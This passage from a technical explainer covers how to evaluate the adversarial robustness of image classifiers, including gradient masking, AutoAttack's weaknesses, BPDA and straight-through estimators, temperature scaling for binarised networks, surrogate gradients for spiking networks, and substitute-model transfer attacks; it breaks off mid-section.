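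- Defensive distillation trains a network to be extremely confident, which made the gradient numerically unusable. When they computed the loss from the network's raw scores, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.
- An ensemble had survived ten steps of PGD with 48% accuracy. A hundred steps brought it to 0%.
- A defence based on JPEG compression kept 74% when the attack ignored the compression and transferred its examples from the undefended network. With BPDA and a better choice of attack, about 1% remained.

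Silent success was a bug in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries. Pintor and colleagues also tested the indicators on two evaluations they considered sound, one of an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. None of the indicators triggered on either.

The unlimited-budget indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered for all six further robust models they tested, on between two and all ten of the inputs, and they call those evaluations unreliable. It shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how much lower the accuracy at 8/255 would be under a better attack. They also caution that, as with software tests, the absence of alarms only rules out the faults one has looked for.

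### Planting an adversarial example

All the tests so far run an attack on a model whose true robustness is unknown. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead modify the model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then check whether the attack finds it. For a network that ends in a linear layer, the test works as follows.

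1. Around a test input, draw some random points well inside the budget and others on its boundary.
2. Run all of them through the network up to the last layer and record the features that come out.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the boundary points. If it cannot do so perfectly, skip this input.
4. Attack the altered network from the original input, with exactly the attack used in the evaluation.

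Every boundary point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original model. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack with about the same number of queries, because passing the test means little if random guessing also passes. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

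The test itself doesn't use gradients, so it works equally well for transfer and query attacks, which makes it useful for the models considered here. However, it can't be applied to them unchanged. A tree ensemble has no last linear layer to replace. In a sign network, if inner and boundary points produce the same row of +1s and −1s, no new layer can separate them and the test has to skip the input. A simpler substitute in such cases is to try the attack on a small model of the same family whose minimum distortion is known, such as the grey-pixel classifier, on which PGD fails.

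### AutoAttack and its parts

Many evaluators skip this investigation and run AutoAttack instead. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it because poorly chosen attack settings had made many evaluations unreliable. AutoAttack runs four attacks, counts an input as successfully attacked if any of them works, and needs no tuning.

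- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class, using the gradients of the scores to approximate the boundary by a flat surface.
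- Square Attack is a random search that uses only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries per input.

The DLR loss deals with the overconfidence that erased the gradient of the fifty-times-steeper sigmoid. Write z for the raw scores, or logits, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third largest of them. Then

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by fifty leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone cannot make its gradient vanish. On one CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. That model kept 79.67% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 41.16% against targeted APGD. The ratio needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version for its two-class networks.

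Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. But nearly all of these models had gradients that an attack could follow. When the gradient is exactly zero, the three gradient attacks stay at their starting points, and the result depends entirely on one run of Square Attack.

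Results on the k-winners-take-all network indicate how far to trust that run. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the set of winners changes. FAB-T left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reach. The warning automates the comparison of black-box with white-box attacks, but it cannot help with a model that returns only labels, where Square Attack does little better than random sampling.

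### A smooth front end that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack can also fail badly on a fully differentiable model. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional network, designed to remove noise from images, in front of a trained classifier. This front end has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD examples, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The front end hardly changed the images, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same.

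PGD alone reduces an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the combined model that used it as the classifier kept 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack reduced the combined model to 1%, so at this stage comparison with a black-box attack revealed the masking. They then built a randomised ensemble of three such models, in which one model, picked at random, answers each query. The table gives the results for classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255 on 500 images.

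| Attack | Single model | Randomised ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, then Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have reported about 90.8% robust accuracy for an ensemble whose robust accuracy is at most 18.2%. The successful attack is adaptive, meaning that its designers fitted it to this model. The front end returns almost the same image it receives, so they computed adversarial examples for the classifier behind it and fed those to the whole model.

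How can a function that barely changes its input ruin the gradient? Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults and found none. The gradients were neither missing nor unusually small, and the extreme values were ten to a hundred times larger than in an ordinary network. They do not identify the exact mechanism, but a one-dimensional function shows that nothing exotic is necessary:

g(x) = x + 0.002 · sin(10,000x)

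The function g moves x by at most 0.002, half a brightness step, but its slope ranges from −19 to 21 and has the wrong sign at 48% of points. PGD would therefore step in the wrong direction almost half the time. Comparing g at two points 0.06 apart shows the correct upward trend, which would explain why attacks that take larger trial steps worked on the single model. Training rewards the front end for making PGD fail, and a ripple like this is presumably easier to learn in one epoch than real robustness.

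Randomness protects the ensemble's remaining weak spot by interfering with Square Attack. The attack keeps a trial change if the score gets worse for the true class, but when a different model may answer each query, much of the difference between two scores comes from the switch of model. Randomness alone was not enough to defeat AutoAttack. On ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that is easy to overlook and recommends its version for random models, which omits Square Attack.

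Some of the simpler checks would still have raised suspicion. The accuracy of the models with front ends fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence, also combined randomness with masking. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and pools the results from different layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used standard adaptive techniques to reduce its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They had to correct their first report because a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. An evaluator who breaks a model should therefore save the altered inputs, measure each change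 again with separate code, and run the saved inputs through the original model.

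## Supplying a substitute gradient

Once the evaluator knows which operation blocks the gradient, the easiest fix is to replace only that operation's derivative and leave the model unchanged. In the grey-picture classifier, that operation is the sign function, whose derivative is zero. If the attack code uses 1 instead, the calculated derivative of the output with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. One FGSM step of 0.03 then makes the harmful change worked out earlier, and the original classifier, with its sign function still in place, gives the wrong answer.

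The derivative of the sign function is never 1, but 1 works as a substitute because it has the right sign. A higher score can switch the output from −1 to +1 but never the other way.

### The straight-through estimator and BPDA

Using 1 as the derivative of a step function is called the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described it in 2013 as a way to train networks that contain such steps, and Athalye and colleagues applied it to attacks. Their simplest case is a defence that cleans an image with a function g, such as JPEG compression, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaning has no useful derivative, but it hardly changes the image, so g is close to the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attack can therefore use 1 as the derivative of g.

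1. Clean the current image x with the real g, classify the result with f, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of f, at the cleaned image g(x).
3. Skip g on the way back, and treat this gradient as the gradient with respect to x.
4. Take the usual PGD step on x, project, and start again.

In one line, where L is the loss as a function of the image that f receives:

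∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L evaluated at g(x)

BPDA extends this to a blocking operation anywhere in a model. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs are close to the blocking layer's. The forward pass uses the real layer, and the backward pass uses the derivative of h in place of the layer's own. The straight-through estimator is the case where h returns its input unchanged.

Every step then follows a slightly wrong direction, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They also note that BPDA can help with layers that have a derivative, if that derivative gives a poor search direction.

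### Why the forward pass has to stay real

Replacing the step function in both the forward and backward passes and attacking the resulting smooth model can fail, because the smooth model may classify an input differently from the real one. Suppose a network applies the sign function to three hidden values, adds the results and outputs +1 if the total is positive. For an input whose correct label is +1, the hidden values are 0.1, 0.2 and −3. The real network computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and classifies the input correctly. A copy without the sign functions computes 0.1 + 0.2 − 3 = −2.7 and misclassifies it. An attack on the copy would therefore stop before changing any pixels and return an image that the real network classifies correctly.

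With BPDA, the forward pass gives the real total of 1, so the attack continues. The backward pass pushes all three hidden values down. As soon as the first one drops below zero, the total becomes −1 and the real network fails.

Athalye and colleagues found the same in practice. Against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, replacing the cleaning step in both passes was ineffective. Against thermometer encoding, replacing the encoding in both passes was many times less effective than replacing it only in the backward pass. There are exceptions, such as the front end that defeated AutoAttack, which Boytsov and colleagues could leave out of both passes.

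### Thermometer encoding

In 2018, Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, the row of on-off switches described earlier, to make networks less linear. With l switches, switch k is on if the colour value x is greater than k/l, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The gradient is zero, but an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can still flip a switch for about 56% of the colour range, because those values lie close enough to one of the nine steps.

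For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

h(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives the real code. (Their paper has "floor", which would round them down to ten zeros.) The derivative of h is 1 for switches that are on and 0 for those that are off, so the gradient for a colour value is the sum of the gradients for its switches that are on. h does badly in the forward pass because the classifier was trained only on zeros and ones, so its output for values like 0.56 and 0.06 is a poor guide to its output for a real code.

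Buckman and colleagues had designed an attack for encoded inputs. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, it reduced an ordinarily trained network with thermometer encoding to 50% accuracy. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. They had also trained a network on examples from their own attack, and it kept 80% accuracy against that attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of a network with plain adversarial training and no encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because the network had learned to resist an attack that was too weak. The original paper already contained a sign of masking, since adversarial examples from another model had reduced the 80% to 67%.

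### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the table lists these first. L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel, and the accuracies are for each defence without additional adversarial training.

| Defence | Data and budget | What worked against it | Accuracy left |
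|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | High-confidence examples built without regard to the detector | 5% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression and image quilting | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | BPDA, with averaging (EOT) for the random ones | 0% |
| Random removal of activations | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Gradients averaged over ten runs | 0% |
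| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits, L2 0.005 | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Ordinary iterative attacks, which only confirmed the original claim | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | The same | 15% |

Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that was not completely broken. It replaces each input with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generated images themselves, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search is imperfect and often returns a different image, which makes the attack fail. BPDA succeeded on 45% of inputs against the real version. The defence therefore withstood the attack on the other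 55% because of its faulty search, and a better search would make it weaker.

BPDA was used in four of the seven cases. The PixelDefend paper considered an attack through the whole model but dismissed it, because differentiating through the cleaning step took a lot of computation and made the gradient vanish. BPDA avoids both problems because it never differentiates that step.

### A claim of robustness for binarised networks

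The problem is subtler with binarised networks because they usually keep the straight-through estimator used in training, which lets PGD make some progress from the start. When PGD then fails on many inputs, the failure looks like robustness.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness to some attacks as a benefit of binarisation, alongside lower memory use and faster computation. They trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, once using the network itself and once using a substitute model. The table gives the accuracy of their largest networks under attack.

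| Network | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM on a substitute model |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scale factor | 16% | 54% |

The attack on the substitute did about three times as much damage to the plain binary network as the direct attack, which used the network's own weights. This is one of the warning signs of masking. In the other two networks, the direct attack was much stronger than the attack on the substitute. The plain binary network appeared far more robust than the full-precision one under the direct attack, but adding the learned scale factor, a small multiplier in the hidden layers, was enough to remove that apparent advantage.

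Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected two kinds of masking. The first comes from weights of ±1, which are large for a neural network and make the raw scores about four times as large as in their other networks. The predicted probabilities then saturate, as in defensive distillation. The second comes from the jagged derivatives of a network with sign activations, and they thought this kind would be harder to overcome.

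They also tried choosing one layer's weights at random on every run. After 100 steps of a strong iterative attack, a network of this kind kept 71% accuracy, while the best full-precision network kept 1.8%. The 71% is weak evidence of robustness because the attack was far from finished, and accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 steps. The network also changed at each step of the attack, which calls for averaging the gradient over many random draws of the weights.

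### Rescaling the scores

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, followed up the saturation problem on CIFAR-10. The softmax function turns a network's logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the input is then a product of two factors:

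∇L = (p − y) · J

Here y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, J is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, and the error signal is p − y. If the network gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1, then p equals y, so the error signal and the gradient are both zero, even if J is informative.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, multiplies all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax:

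p(β) = softmax(βz)  and  ∇L = β · (p(β) − y) · J

Multiplying the logits by a positive β keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same. In the grey-picture example, the fifty-times-steeper sigmoid had a score of 100, and its probability rounded to 1. With β = 0.02, the score is 2 again and the probability is 0.88. The error signal is −0.12 and J is 50 times each weight, so the gradient per pixel is about 0.02 × 0.12 × 50 = 0.12 in size, the same as with the ordinary sigmoid.

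A very small β causes a different problem. The L∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so scaling the gradient by β has no effect. But as β approaches zero, the probabilities even out, and the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes equally instead of the easiest one to reach. This would explain why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD against an adversarially trained full-precision network, which kept 61.27% accuracy instead of 48.73%.

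Gupta and Ajanthan give two recipes for choosing β.

- The first sets β so that the singular values of βJ, which measure how strongly the network stretches small changes, average 1. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the probability of the true class at least ρ below 1. With d classes and a gap γ between the highest and lowest logit, this holds whenever β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ. For ten classes and their choice of ρ = 0.01, the limit is 6.8/γ.
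- The second tries 100 values of β for each image and takes the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to the input, as measured by the size of the matrix of second derivatives.

The table gives the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column uses the first recipe.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Square Attack | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
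| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

An evaluator who ran standard PGD on the last network would have measured 78% robust accuracy, but the true figure is at most 0.01%. Random restarts help little because they don't restore the error signal. Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack, needs no gradient, but it is not a reliable substitute for an attack that uses a repaired gradient. On the ResNet-18 with binary activations, it left 21.45% robust accuracy, while the repaired gradient attack left 0.03%. Square Attack was also weaker than unrepaired PGD on that network, so an evaluator comparing the two would have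 seen no sign of masking.

Gupta and Ajanthan ran masking checks on the ResNet-18. Two indicated masking, because more PGD steps did not strengthen the attack and adversarial examples from an ordinary floating-point network were more effective than the white-box attack. Another check did not indicate masking, because raising the budget increased the success rate. They attributed this increase to PGD's random start.

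Their measurements suggest that rescaling does more than make zero gradients non-zero. If every entry of a CIFAR-10 gradient is non-zero, the vector of its signs has a length of about 55. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average length was 44, as expected if about a fifth of the images had zero gradients. Rescaling raised it to 55. For the ResNet-18 with both binary weights and binary activations, the length was already 55 before rescaling, yet rescaling still reduced accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. In that network, rescaling must have improved the direction of the gradient, presumably by changing how much weight each wrong class receives.

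Temperature scaling acts only on the output. If J is zero, βJ is zero for every β, so a network with sign activations needs the straight-through estimator before rescaling. The DLR loss in AutoAttack addresses the same saturation. It worked almost as well as temperature scaling on the VGG-16 with binary activations, leaving 0.38% accuracy, but it left 6.32% on the corresponding ResNet-18.

Binarised networks can keep some of the robustness that Galloway and colleagues hoped for if they are trained on adversarial examples. Gupta and Ajanthan trained networks with binary weights this way, and these kept between 39% and 42% accuracy against the strongest of their attacks. Rescaling lowered the figures by two points at most, so the robustness survives a repaired gradient. But a full-precision network with the same training kept 47%, so binarisation lowered accuracy by five to eight points. They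 also found no masking in ImageNet networks that keep their first and last layers in floating point and include scale factors in between. Ordinary PGD broke those networks completely, much as FGSM had broken the digit networks with a learned scale factor.

### Surrogate gradients for spiking networks

Write u for a spiking neuron's running total, called the membrane potential, minus its firing threshold. The output is a step function of u, and a surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for the derivative of this step. Attacking with one amounts to BPDA at every neuron and every time step, with real spikes in the forward pass. A common choice is the arctangent surrogate:

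g(u) = α / ( 2 · [1 + (π/2 · αu)²] )

The substitute gradient is a bump centred on the threshold, and α sets its sharpness. The area under the curve is always 1, so a larger α makes the bump taller and narrower.

The earlier example illustrates the effect of α. With a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.3, the neuron fires at the fourth step.

| Step | Potential | Distance u from the threshold | g(u) with α = 2 | g(u) with α = 20 |
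|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.700 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.570 | −0.430 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.813 | −0.187 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.032 | +0.032 | 0.99 | 5.02 |

A slight change to the input can affect only the spike at step 4. The sharp surrogate reflects this, since its derivative at step 4 is 18 times its derivative at step 3. The flat surrogate gives step 3 three quarters as much influence as step 4, even though no small change can produce a spike at step 3. But the sharp surrogate nearly removes a neuron from the gradient if it stays 0.7 away from the threshold, even when small changes to many pixels, within the budget, could together make it fire. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes these faults as gradient vanishing, caused by a surrogate that is too sharp, and gradient mismatch, caused by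 one that is too flat.

The finished network's spikes do not depend on the surrogate used in training, so an attacker can choose a different one. The training surrogate is often a poor choice because the network's builder picked it for adjusting weights, not for changing inputs. Lun and colleagues proposed a bell curve centred near the threshold, whose width is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials in the network under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) warn that attacking with the training surrogate, which they call common practice, can give a false sense of security. They ran every attack with surrogates of different shapes and widths, and counted the attack on an image as successful if any of them worked.

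Using the set of surrogates made the attacks clearly stronger. On one network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, an earlier attack designed for spiking networks left 15.7% accuracy after ten PGD steps. PGD with the set of surrogates left 9.2%, and even one-step FGSM with the set left 14.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their main spiking network kept 21.1% accuracy against the strongest gradient attack with the set of surrogates and 36.3% against Square Attack. The ordinary network from which they had converted it kept 19.3% and 32.7%. They regard Square Attack as the fairer comparison because it treats both networks alike. But it left each network's accuracy at least 13 points higher than the gradient attack did, so a lead of about four points under Square Attack is weak evidence about which network is more robust.

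### A surrogate that adapts its sharpness

A set of surrogates still uses the same sharpness for all neurons, although some of them sit close to the threshold and others far away. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, set a separate sharpness for each neuron at each time step and for each input. They start from a measure of how far a surrogate has vanished at a distance x from the threshold, which is the share of its area that lies closer to the threshold than x:

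G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −|x| to |x|

Let G(x) be the fraction of the derivative's total area that lies within distance x of the threshold. For the arctangent surrogate, G(x) = (2/π) · arctan(π/2 · αx). At a distance of 0.7, G is 0.73 for α = 2 and 0.97 for α = 20. For the exact derivative of a step, G is 1 at every distance except zero.

The aim is the sharpest surrogate whose average G stays below a chosen limit A. Because G rises ever more slowly with distance, its average over many distances is at most its value at the average distance (Jensen's inequality). The limit therefore holds if

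α ≤ ω / (average of |u|)

where ω is the value of αx at which G reaches A. For the arctangent surrogate and A = 0.87, ω is about 3.1. If the distances in the table above stayed as they are, the neuron would get α = 4.4 at step 1 and nearly 100 at step 4.

During an attack the distances keep changing, so Wang and colleagues track them with running averages. After every forward pass, each neuron updates two numbers for each time step and computes its sharpness from them:

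M ← 0.9 M + 0.1 |u|

D ← 0.9 D + 0.1 · | |u| − M |

α = ω / (M + 1.5 D)

M tracks the average distance and D tracks how much it varies. Adding D makes the surrogate a little flatter for neurons whose potential fluctuates a lot. Wang and colleagues combine this surrogate with a version of PGD with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel, because they found that standard PGD had not converged even after hundreds of steps.

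They tested the method on adversarially trained networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 using their version of PGD, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. HART is an earlier method that combines derivatives with respect to firing rates and spike times.

| Neuron model | HART | Surrogate of Lun and colleagues | Training surrogate | Adaptive surrogate |
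|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 79.49% | 68.76% | 75.11% | 88.44% |
| Integrate-and-fire (no leak) | 65.22% | 68.13% | 76.54% | 90.47% |
| Parallel spiking neuron (no reset, learned thresholds) | 43.43% | 69.27% | 78.62% | 98.56% |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, random input coding | 63.60% | 57.14% | 60.64% | 62.84% |

The third row has the widest range. The network withstands more than half of the attacks that use one substitute gradient but fewer than 2% of those that use another. HART's 43% is partly due to a mismatch, because its derivation assumes a neuron that resets after firing. But the surrogate from the network's own training also missed a fifth of the images that the adaptive surrogate broke. The fourth row is an exception, where HART did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate.

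Lun and colleagues reported that their surrogate did better than the training surrogate, but here it did worse in all four rows. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons stopped after ten PGD steps and so favored methods that start fast. Their own attack was still improving slightly after 1,000 steps.

Much of the improvement is available without the adaptive method. On the leaky integrate-and-fire network, the training surrogate reached 75.11%, and an arctangent surrogate with a single, well-chosen sharpness α for all neurons reached 84.04%. Adapting α to each neuron added four more points. An evaluator with little time should therefore at least try a range of α values. The adaptive method does not take much longer, though, at 15.4 seconds for 100 steps on 256 images, compared with 11.3 for the training surrogate.

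In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. This also matters for adversarial training, which for spiking networks usually uses five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate. The networks therefore learn to resist a weak attack, as the network with thermometer encoding did.

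### Do sparse gradients make spiking networks robust?

Several recent papers argue that spiking networks are robust when their input gradients are sparse, meaning many entries are zero. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, make this claim for networks without any defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best network kept 40.55% accuracy under PGD, while a spiking network with a dedicated defence kept 22.71%. They attribute the sparsity partly to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of the image and passes a gradient only to that value. When they used average pooling instead, the gradients became denser, accuracy under PGD fell to 33.29%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose by two points.

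The evaluator computes both the gradient and the attack from the same surrogate, which undermines the argument. A sparse gradient may mean that few pixels matter, or that the attack cannot identify the ones that do. All 100 entries of the grey-picture classifier's gradient are zero, yet the classifier fails at a budget of 0.03. Replacing max pooling does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the change makes the network easier to attack by gradient whether or not it makes the network less robust.

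Luu and Luu also used a light attack, running PGD for seven steps, and report no surrogate other than the one from training. Their input coding turns each pixel into a series of on-off spikes, so the attack needs a stand-in derivative there too. To rule out masking, they checked that the size of the gradients was stable, but a gradient of ordinary size can still point in the wrong direction. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results and call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients.

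Their 40.55% accuracy under attack means that the network still correctly classified 55% of the images it had originally got right. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network of the same general design, with the same type of neuron, and it classified fewer than 10% of the images correctly. The two networks differ in depth and input coding, but it would be surprising if the undefended one were really several times more robust.

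Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, train for sparsity by penalising membrane potentials close to the threshold and adding noise to the neurons. They reason correctly that a potential far from the threshold needs a larger change to flip the spike. This is a real margin, like the margin of 2 in the grey picture. But moving potentials away from the threshold also moves them to where a surrogate of fixed sharpness has vanished. The defence therefore weakens the standard attack even as it may strengthen the network.

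Their results under longer attacks suggest that much of the effect is of the second kind. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network kept 11.67% accuracy after 7 PGD steps, 6.14% after 10, 1.52% after 20 and 0.45% after 40. With adversarial training, the defence kept 20.11% after 40 steps, compared with 12.93% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 they also tried an automatic version of PGD and averaged its gradients over the noise. After 7 steps their method kept 18.93% accuracy, compared with 14.48% for an older method that penalises dense gradients directly. After 40 steps the gap had narrowed to 7.53% against 7.20%. The natural next test would be a surrogate that becomes flatter as potentials move away from the threshold, since it is designed for the situation their penalty creates.

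The best evidence for sparse gradients comes from the tests with the adaptive surrogate, which included that older method. A network with adversarial training alone misclassified 88.44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, while one that also had the sparsity penalty misclassified 77.00%, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. With the training surrogate, the figures were 75.11% and 60.37%. The stronger attack therefore raised both error rates substantially but narrowed the gap between the networks only from about 15 percentage points to 11. Some of the benefit of sparse gradients may well be real when they are combined with adversarial training, though it is much smaller than the early figures for undefended networks suggest.

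## Attacking through a differentiable substitute model

A surrogate derivative suits a model in which one kind of operation blocks the gradient and has an obvious smooth approximation. It is awkward for a boosted ensemble, which may contain thousands of thresholds to smooth. The evaluator can instead train a differentiable substitute to imitate the target, attack the substitute with FGSM or PGD, and run the altered inputs through the target. This transfer attack often works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

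### Training the substitute and scoring the attack

Papernot and colleagues designed the usual procedure for an attacker who sees only the target's labels. Only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the target can be any kind of model.

1. Collect some typical inputs. For handwritten digits, 100 to 150 images were enough. Record how many there are and where they come from.
2. Label them with the target's own answers, including its mistakes.
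3. Train the substitute on these labels. Record the share of held-out inputs on which substitute and target agree.
4. Create a new input from each old one with the formula below, and go back to the second step. Record the number of queries, and stop when agreement no longer rises.
5. Attack the substitute within the budget. Record the success rate on the substitute itself.
6. Run every altered input through the target. Record how many of the inputs that it had classified correctly it now gets wrong.

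The formula for the fourth step is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x))

where c is the target's label for x, F_c is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is the step size (0.1 for digits). It moves the input in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so that the target's label there is informative. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new inputs, the substitutes failed to learn.

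A step with positive λ raises the score of the current class and so moves away from the boundary, while a step with negative λ moves towards it. Switching the sign of λ every three rounds raised a neural substitute's agreement with a neural target from 78% to 89%, and with a nearest-neighbour target from 82% to 86%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that switching helps because steps in one direction eventually leave the valid range of pixel values. The extra labels near the boundary probably help too.

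Each round doubles the data, so 100 images become 102,400 after ten rounds. Sampling only 400 images per round from the fourth round on cut the total to 3,600 queries. Evaluators who test their own model have no query limit and can also label the whole training set.

Agreement is the most important of these records, but it is easy to overrate. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of inputs even if neither imitates the other. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that agreement rises with the target's accuracy, and that substitutes copy the target's mistakes least accurately. The evaluator should therefore measure agreement separately on the inputs that the target gets wrong, and on altered inputs within the budget, since the attack will search among those.

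The final score also depends on which inputs the evaluator counts. Suppose the target classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. The attack fools the substitute on 760 of these, and 300 of those 760 altered inputs also fool the target, so the transfer rate is 39%. Of the 140 altered inputs that don't fool the substitute, 20 fool the target. These are adversarial examples too, so the target's robust accuracy is at most (900 − 320) / 1,000 = 58%. Only this bound belongs in a claim about the target's robustness, though the transfer rate helps diagnose the attack.

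### First evidence from trees and nearest neighbours

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer between five kinds of classifier for handwritten digits: a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained each one on the true labels rather than on another classifier's outputs, and attacked most of them with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

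The decision tree was the most vulnerable, even though it has no gradient. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples built on other models, including 87.42% of those built on logistic regression. The deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, like the deep network, withstood most examples from other kinds of model. It does less well against a substitute that matches its structure. Instead of copying the label of the closest stored example, a smoothed version lets every stored example z vote with a weight that falls with distance:

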